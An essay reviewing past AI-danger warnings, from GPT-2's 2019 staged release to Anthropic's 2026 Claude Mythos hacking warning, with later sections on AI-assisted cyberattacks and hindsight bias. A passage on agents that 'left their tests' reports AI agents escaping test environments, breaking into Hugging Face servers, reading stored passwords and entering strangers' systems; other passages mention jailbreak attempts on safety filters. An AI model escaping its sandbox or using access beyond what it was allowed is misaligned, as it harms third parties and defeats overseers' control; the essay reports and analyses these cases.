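To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February. They seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

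The search provided weak evidence about the full model, which was not yet public during those nine months. It was also unlikely to find the most capable offenders. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

### Critics and copies

Many academic researchers objected to the announcement within a day. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, summarised their two main complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019): the model was nothing special, and OpenAI was withholding it only to generate hype. Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but he thought the first complaint missed the point because the public cares about what a technology can do, not whether its design is new.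 The second complaint concerns OpenAI's motives, so the warning could be true even if that complaint were correct.

Howard doubted whether withholding the model would work. He estimated that an organisation could train a copy in a month by renting 80 graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government that wanted to swing an election could easily afford this, but it would be too expensive for small organisations that might work on defences. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

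He expected that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended the company in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, expected a version to be online within a few months. Both were about right. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version, partly to show that they could. The chip company Nvidia also trained a model of the same type that month, more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

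Howard and Zelikman predicted harm less accurately, and both went further than OpenAI had. Howard was "sure" that people would use the model maliciously and wrote that it would be a powerful tool for influencing public debate "at massive scale". Zelikman thought that sites like Reddit would be "basically flooded" with realistic fake posts if somebody published a complete model of this kind. OpenAI published one that November, and no such flood followed in the next few years. Misuse was harder to predict than copying because the price of the computers needed to copy GPT-2 was public, while there were no comparable figures for how many people would want to misuse it.

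### Did GPT-2 itself do serious harm?

The 2019 warning is easier to judge if we separate three claims that people have read into it: that GPT-2 itself would do serious harm, that people would misuse cheap machine-written text as models improved, and that the benefits of delaying the release outweighed the drawbacks.

Critics who call OpenAI's warning wrong usually have in mind the claim that GPT-2 would do serious harm. OpenAI never flatly asserted this, but "too dangerous to release" implies it. On the available evidence, the critics are right. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, after a nine-month delay, and anybody with modest technical skill could then run it. Serious harm still did not follow, so the delay cannot explain its absence.

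A claim without a date can normally stay open for ever, but a claim about one product can be settled once that product is obsolete. OpenAI began offering GPT-2's much stronger successor, GPT-3, to outside developers in June 2020. As better models became available, people had less reason to choose GPT-2 for a spam or propaganda campaign. If GPT-2 had not done serious harm by the early 2020s, it was not going to do so later.

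Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, came to much the same conclusion in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with significantly better systems that came out far later. A small doubt remains because governments could quite possibly have used GPT-2 in a campaign that nobody noticed, but a campaign that did serious harm would probably have left some trace by now.

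### Did people misuse machine-written text as models improved?

The kinds of misuse OpenAI warned about in 2019 did appear, and fairly soon. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had limited the length of the model's output, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. The limits had little effect on violations. Many of the users it caught were doing other things, such as sending spam for dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. The 2019 list of possible misuses had included spam, so it was a better guide to what happened than the company's later judgment about which items to worry about.

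By 2026 OpenAI had described cases that resembled every item on the list. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a fake dating agency that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to lure young men in Indonesia. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described people who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas for social media and asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

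None of this shows how much harm the text did. Some of the best evidence on that comes from *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026. The company had banned the accounts of two groups, one in Russia and one in Iran, that were using ChatGPT in covert political campaigns.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, which about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. That is roughly six a month, or less than one a month for each invented journalist, which a few human writers could have managed without help. One outlet had a potential audience of almost 2 million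 Facebook followers, but that figure does not show how many people read these articles. The group also produced batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

The Russian campaign had more visible effects. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted.

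That rating applies to the campaign as a whole, and ChatGPT played a limited part in it. The operators mainly used it to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them producing material for the campaign. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

OpenAI judged that the two campaigns covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier, although a photo caption in the article described propaganda "on a mass scale". OpenAI's other reports from 2026 are consistent with its assessment. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. *Disrupting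 a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that used a very old tactic, promoting a self-described expert community in Israel.

These reports may understate the problem. OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches on its own service, and a careful group could run a downloadable model without any company watching. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that misuse of its products is under control. But propaganda has to reach an audience to work, and reaching one is hard to hide. The Iranian comments appeared in public, and hardly anybody responded.

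Better writing would not necessarily have changed that. In *Import AI 414*, Clark reported an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people towards correct or false answers. Participants in such an experiment have agreed to read what the model writes, but a propagandist first has to get strangers to pay attention. Making text easier to produce does little to help with that when there is so much text already.

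OpenAI was therefore right about the kinds of misuse to expect from machine-written text, and right that AI would reduce the work involved. The prediction was also easy to fulfil, because OpenAI named no minimum amount of harm and a single spammer would have been enough. The campaigns that OpenAI has exposed give little support to a stronger reading of the prediction, that machine-written propaganda would transform politics within a few years. OpenAI's list of misuses was also incomplete. Clark thinks the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024 was probably low-grade content produced to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed because it was not thinking of ordinary commerce as malicious.

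The Russian campaign used models several generations newer than GPT-2, so it is not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. A 2019 warning about that particular model does not become correct because of what people did with ChatGPT in 2026. Critics make the opposite mistake when they cite GPT-2's harmlessness as evidence that people had no reason to worry about machine-written text.

### Was the delay worth its cost?

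Judging OpenAI's decision to wait only by the absence of harm afterward would be outcome bias, a mistake discussed below. The case for waiting depended partly on how much misuse a delay could prevent.

Delaying the release could not prevent much misuse. If Howard's estimate was right, a well-funded propagandist could train a copy for about $100,000, so OpenAI could mainly keep the model from people with less money and skill. Solaiman and colleagues accepted this and wrote that staged release would mostly affect offenders at the low and middle ends of that range. By November even that benefit had largely gone, because other groups had released larger models. OpenAI wrote that it was keeping to its schedule anyway to give the community a complete test case of a staged release.

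The delay did modest harm. Small developers had to wait for a tool that some of them would have used well. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. Clark suspects that the delay even led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Gokaslan and Cohen's version fits that explanation fairly well. The GROVER model, another of Clark's examples, fits it less well, because the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released it in stages.

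OpenAI learned of the Cornell and Middlebury results during the nine months before it released the full model, and it could have stopped the release if they had been alarming. It also hoped to set an example. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the delay was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

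The precedent had mixed results. Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on attempts like this one. Shevlane found some minor successes in changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall and a good deal of resistance. Staged release also fails if the model is leaked early. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

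The delay is easiest to defend as an experiment under uncertainty, because it made other people wait only a few months and gave researchers time to make some useful measurements. It did little to keep the technology from dangerous people, for reasons Howard had explained the day after the announcement.

### The dispute over the lesson

In 2024, Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the episode and argued that people who understand a technology can often foresee how others will misuse it, but have "a poor record" of predicting the misuse's timing, scale, and severity. He considered this a big problem when they use such predictions to justify policy in the present.

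OpenAI's February 2019 announcement made no prediction about timing or severity, so a reader could not have found this failure in the text. Clark recalled that he and his colleagues had seen the misuses as "imminent and significant". Memories of old forecasts are not always reliable, but a record from the time supports his. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, wrote that the threats from less skilled offenders were "not as immediate as we previously thought", so the company evidently had expected trouble sooner.

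Clark also explained that the timing was off because he and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, when hardly any organisation had comparable skill and resources. Large numbers of ordinary people started to misuse language models only after products such as ChatGPT made them easy to use. The 2019 report had also warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people do harm, and that it was hard to predict when one would appear.

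He regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment to support each misuse it listed. It had run one for fake news but not for impersonation. He had become wary of proposals such as licences for AI developers, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He also doubted that anyone could have controlled GPT-2 for long, estimating that the cost of training such a model had fallen from about $100,000 to $500 in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the later figure at around $20. These are good reasons to be careful about permanent rules based on uncertain forecasts, but weaker reasons to object to a nine-month delay that OpenAI could have ended at any time.

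In March 2025 OpenAI discussed the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress and prefers what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system and learning from how people use it.

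Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped write the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that the GPT-2 release was an early case of iterative deployment, not an alternative to it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also denied that any of the caution had depended on a belief in sudden progress.

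The documents from 2019 support most of what he says. OpenAI did release the model in steps, but it described that plan only in May. In its February announcement, it said only that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the matter again later. It gave spam and disinformation as its reasons and made no argument about a sudden leap to AGI. But preparing for AGI was part of its thinking. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. OpenAI's 2025 account was therefore right that it had been practicing for AGI, but the reason it gave is doubtful, because people can want that kind of practice whether they expect sudden or gradual progress.

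Brundage worried more about the standard of proof. He thought OpenAI's new account encouraged people to treat concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He and Clark differ most on this point. Clark wants strong evidence before anyone restricts a technology because of a predicted harm, while Brundage fears that developers who wait for such evidence will release a dangerous system before they have it. Either position could be right even if GPT-2 was harmless.

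In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Brundage. He accepted that GPT-2's effect on malicious use had turned out to be "nothing", but pointed out that nobody knew this when critics were demanding the full model's immediate release. He also argued that because AI is improving exponentially, people who respond only to the harm they can already see will respond too late.

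Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had tested the model's effects "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", but the company could not recall a version that people had already downloaded. It could only have stopped before publishing the next size. The comparison works better for models that a developer keeps on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, because the developer can withdraw everyone's access if something goes wrong.

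## Was the warning about Claude Mythos disproved?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. In June the company released a model of the same class to the public, and critics called the warning a second false alarm, after GPT-2. It was too early to judge the harm, because only about fifty organisations could then use the abilities Anthropic had warned about. But outside analysts could largely determine by June whether the model was as capable as Anthropic had claimed.

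### What Anthropic warned of

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026, *Project Glasswing*, made a claim about capability and a claim about harm. The capability claim was that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

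Anthropic's warning of harm was conditional. It expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It also wrote that without the necessary safeguards, these abilities could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". It gave no probability, date or measure of severity. The closest it came to a timeline was saying that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

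So the warning contains two predictions. One is that a careless or hostile group will soon obtain a model this good, and the other is that harm will follow if that happens. If no such group ever obtains one, the first prediction is wrong and the second is never tested.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for the time before that happened. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to let all its users have models of that class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. A later public release with safeguards was therefore part of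 the plan in April.

### The June releases

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the version for everybody, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. If they linked a request to hacking, it went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the hacking filters, and at first only the Glasswing organisations could use it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the difference that day.

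In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to bypass them. Outsiders who did try spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

Fable 5 was available to the public for only three days at first. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws,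 and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the unfiltered hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes public, Mythos 5 goes to Glasswing | the Glasswing organisations |
| 12 June | both new models go offline | nobody, in the case of the new models |
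| 26 June | US government approves the return of Mythos 5 | a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | the same US organisations, with others to follow |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access | security professionals who qualify |

### The verdict after two months

In June, Marcus reminded readers in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that he had told them not to panic. He wrote that two months had passed, "the world has not ended", and Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and put its supposedly dangerous model on sale. He compared the episode with GPT-2, because several people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement had later moved to Anthropic, and called the pattern "scare, hype, release".

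Marcus was right that the world had not ended and that a Mythos-class model was on sale, but neither fact contradicts what Anthropic wrote in April. The company had not predicted a disaster within two months, and it had said it wanted to release such models once it had adequate safeguards. Marcus was attacking the claim that Mythos was "too dangerous to release". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, uses nearly the same phrase in a photo caption. The phrase is not in the Glasswing announcement, but it fairly summarizes the decision about Mythos Preview itself. Even the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, whose alarm Marcus ridiculed, had written that every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack major infrastructure *if* the tool became widely available.

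Some independent observers had agreed with Anthropic from the start. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

### Warning as marketing

Marcus also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning, and that the release came just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. In his view, the company had once again "played the media like a fiddle".

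The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product too powerful for the public is also advertising it, and this company decided who could test the product. In April, the writer and computer scientist Newport concluded in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

If Anthropic would have issued the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning is not evidence that Mythos was dangerous or that it was harmless. Someone has to test the model to find out. Once outsiders have done so, the company's reasons for issuing the warning matter much less.

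Critics can't infer the company's motive from the sequence of warning, publicity and release. A cynical company would follow that sequence to raise its share price, but an honest company would also follow it under the April plan, building safeguards before releasing a guarded model. To tell the two apart, critics would have to check for things a cynical company would have skimped on, such as working filters.

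### Was the model as capable as Anthropic said?

Newport thought that Mythos was an incremental improvement. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found over 500 exploitable flaws. On a well-known security test, it scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%, a difference he called solid progress, not a "nightmarish leap". The same scores can sound more dramatic as failure rates, because Mythos failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6 (16.9% against 33.4%).

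He also cited experiments in which small, cheap models found the same flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In the best known of these, the security company AISLE gave each model the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. Recognising a flaw in that setting is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. A reader commenting on Newport's article pointed out this help and quoted AISLE's caveat that its results were an upper limit on what the models would manage unaided.

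If the small models really could do the job, that would undermine Anthropic's claim to have built something special, but it would hardly be reassuring, because anybody could already have the dangerous ability. Critics who used the experiment to show that Mythos was ordinary therefore couldn't also use it to show that there was little to fear.

The fullest check was *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separated finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that the April announcement had treated as one.

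Epoch gathered about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for exploits. One contains 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and a model scores higher the more control it gains over the browser. Epoch combined the results into a single index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

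The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, and some of the scores came from the developers. But the UK institute's tests support the same conclusion. In one of its simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Epoch had less evidence about the skill of finding flaws, because models already scored near the maximum on every suitable benchmark. It counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded publicly. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million of free use and a separate OpenAI programme. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

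Experience with curl, a widely used data-transfer program, supports that doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced than the earlier tools. But curl's code was among the most heavily audited in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

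Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws and probably a smaller one in finding them, where its main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Anthropic's capability claim therefore held up well for exploiting flaws, but a leap in finding them remains unproven. Newport was right to demand independent evidence, though most of the evidence went against him.

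### Had the condition been met by June?

Checking the capability claim required only a model and some tests. For the predicted harm to occur, attackers needed access to the model or an equally capable one, missing or broken safeguards, unpatched flaws, and enough time to plan and carry out an attack. From April to June, only vetted organisations had Mythos Preview, so there was very little exposure, in the sense used earlier.

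Two months without a severe attack are very weak evidence against the warning. Suppose someone who believed the warning had put a 5% chance on criminals getting hold of such a model within the two months, and a 20% chance on a severe attack in that time if they did. That person would have expected no such attack with 99% probability, and someone who thought the warning was nonsense would have expected none with 100% probability. The lack of an attack is therefore only about 1.01 times as likely on the second view as on the first.

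Critics had a better argument based on GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. No catastrophe followed its launch, even though, if the two models were equal, it had already given the dangerous abilities to a second company's customers.

Epoch found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing organisations received. Several tests were also so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. Even if the models had been equal, the argument would hold only if GPT-5.5's own safeguards did little to stop attackers, because launching a model does not necessarily give people unguarded access to it.

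Epoch's estimate put the model seven months ahead of trend in April 2026, so ordinary progress would match it around November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the whole interval. That is roughly when the warning could start to be tested. The trend comes mostly from leading companies' models, many of which have filters, so equally capable models that anybody can download and run without filters might come later. An observer in June therefore had no reason to expect the severe consequences yet.

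Marcus could fairly reply that Anthropic had made the claim very hard to disprove. "Could be severe" commits Anthropic to little, and the company partly controls whether the condition is met. Anthropic would have been easier to hold to account if it had named a test score at which it would consider Mythos-level abilities to have spread, and how much damage it expected within a year of that.

### Attacks since June

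Attacks that used AI became much more common in the second half of 2026, or at least people reported many more of them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The number in which the AI carried out part of the attack with some independence grew faster, from 13 (16%) in 2025 to 79 (45%) in 2026.

These are counts of published reports. After April, journalists and security firms had more reason to look for and mention the use of AI in break-ins, which would raise the numbers even if attackers' behavior had not changed. The database also includes frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which have little to do with finding software flaws. Only 57 of its 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

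One case from the autumn shows how little a cyber attack using AI can cost. From 25 September a hacker sent AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, against more than 1,200 websites. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, for about $5,000 in AI fees, or about $50 per company. In October another agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for two days and got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

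The agents in the September attack ran on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and on Anthropic's Claude Code. Forlini does not mention Mythos. The attack supports Anthropic's general point that AI was making hacking cheaper, but also the sceptics' point that attackers didn't need the one model Anthropic had withheld from general sale. The attack also reflects badly on the safeguards of the Claude models on general sale.

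By late October security workers were calling the wave of break-ins "Black October". Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps companies recover from attacks, began turning victims away on 29 October because it had reached capacity, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Marcus (2026) listed the hacks among generative AI's harms on 24 October in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* He agreed with the software executive Marc Benioff, who had called the situation a "Code red". Benioff was endorsing a message from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who expected things to get a lot worse and thought defenders had to hold on for about 18 months.

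Marcus did not withdraw his June verdict, and the autumn attacks didn't strictly require him to, because the world still had not ended. But a reader who took "don't panic" to mean that AI hacking was nothing to worry about would have been poorly prepared for what happened in October.

Other autumn news is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, notes that the records don't show whether AI found a given flaw, and that the group of flaws needing urgent repair has not grown much. Defenders found many of these flaws first. More worryingly, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

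In November, a string of failures hit Microsoft, American air traffic control, several banks and the National Security Agency's classified network. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, at first blamed superintelligence. Mullin told reporters he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the banks and the agency reportedly told Congress that they had overloaded their systems by rushing out repairs for flaws that AI had found. Some official explanations were more ordinary. For example, the air traffic failure happened while a contractor was replacing copper wiring.

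If the rushed repairs did cause some of the failures, then acting on the warning did some harm. Anthropic had warned of attacks, so people who count the failures as proof that it was right are making the same kind of mistake as people who declared it wrong in June.

As of early December, the harm claim is still open. Attacks have very probably become more frequent, as Anthropic said they could, but it is much less clear that they have become severe on the scale of national economies. On its April page, Anthropic put the existing cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, and a comparable estimate for 2026 would test the claim better than any count of incidents. The warning was also conditional on attackers having abilities at the level of Mythos Preview, and it is unclear how many did.

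### Agents that left their tests

A different set of incidents was confused with this debate. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, covered criminals' use of AI and company agents "going off script" as parts of the same October wave. In the agent cases, the developers were testing their own models, and no criminal was involved.

The largest case began at OpenAI in July. Its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. Hugging Face first tried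 to use a commercial AI model in its defence, but the model's safety filters blocked its requests, so it used a downloadable Chinese model instead.

The four Anthropic cases described earlier, in which a misconfigured test left Claude online, were smaller. Anthropic traced the first three incidents to six test runs. Fortune (2026) reported that in the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data because the company shared its name with the test's fictional target. The methods were basic, such as trying weak passwords. According to SecurityWeek, the model in the fourth case accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in the test prevented it. It then went onto the internet and got into a stranger's system. Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

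Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the industry, argue that such hacks mainly show poor security, and that talk of "rogue" models lets companies blame their products. They wrote this in September for MIT Technology Review, whose Japanese edition ran it as *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is superintelligence approaching?"). Their argument fits Anthropic's cases well, since a misconfigured test and weak passwords explain most of what happened. It fits OpenAI's less well, because those agents also identified a recently published flaw in the machine hosting their test environment. The companies are responsible in both cases, regardless of what the models did.

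These incidents could not confirm the April warning, which was about people misusing a model. To prevent misuse, a developer can vet its customers, filter their requests and give defenders a head start. These measures would not have stopped an agent inside the developer's own test, which involved no customers and, in Anthropic's fourth case, ran without the usual filters. Sealed test environments and closer monitoring address that risk, and a company would need them even if it never released the model.

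## How does knowing the outcome distort the verdict?

People who judge an old warning usually know how things turned out, which the person who gave it did not. When Marcus dismissed the Mythos warning in June 2026, he knew that two months had passed without a disaster. Anyone who judges the warning now also knows about the October break-ins. Psychologists have studied the effects of such knowledge since the 1970s and distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker could have known.

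### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments on this effect in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, about 370 students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending.

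| Ending of the war | Average probability from students told no ending | From students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students who had been told an ending rated it likelier than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This could be partly reasonable, since someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how strong they were. So he told another 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students who had not been told the ending would answer. Those who knew an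 ending guessed 8.7 points too high for it. Critics of an old warning have much the same task, because they must judge what someone else could have foreseen.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021, as part of a study with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, concluded that the original was hard to replicate. The exact size of Fischhoff's effect is therefore doubtful, but researchers have also found hindsight bias with other materials and methods.

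One way to measure this distortion is to test people's memory of their own forecasts. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports such a test, based on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their numbers, and 116 people did. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. The share was 67% when people recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months.

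The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. They believed that 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance had happened, so they had been too confident about what would not occur. But going by the chances they remembered giving, hardly anything they had thought unlikely had happened, so a forecaster with a similar memory would see little reason to improve.

Psychologists commonly divide hindsight bias into three parts: misremembering what was predicted ("I said it would happen"), believing the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen") and believing it was foreseeable ("anyone could have seen it coming"). These can occur separately. A critic who has OpenAI's 2019 announcement open can't misremember its wording, but might still think that GPT-2 was always going to be harmless and that OpenAI should have known it.

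### When nothing happens

Many disputes about AI warnings concern harm that has not happened, and the evidence for hindsight bias is weaker in such cases. In the Nixon study, when people believed that events had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving them lower probabilities than they actually had. That share is too close to half to rule out chance.

The effect also depended on the original forecast. For things that people believed had not happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted this line to the typical answers, in percentage points:

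Remembered probability = 7 + 0.63 × original probability

Somebody who had said 60% would typically remember about 45%, while somebody who had said 10% would remember about 13%. A low forecast has little room to shrink in memory, so people who gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe probably won't remember giving a lower one.

Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may take less notice of things that fail to happen. They also pointed out that Nixon's trips were known for producing less than observers had expected, so some of the things that did not happen were memorable surprises.

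A quiet outcome may influence people more once somebody announces it. The students who read that the Gurkha war had ended in stalemate raised their estimates for a stalemate by about 15 points, although neither side had won. A commentator who writes that the world has not ended likewise presents the absence of a disaster as a result. That could make the calm look more inevitable to readers than if nobody had mentioned it, but this is a guess based on laboratory experiments that did not test it.

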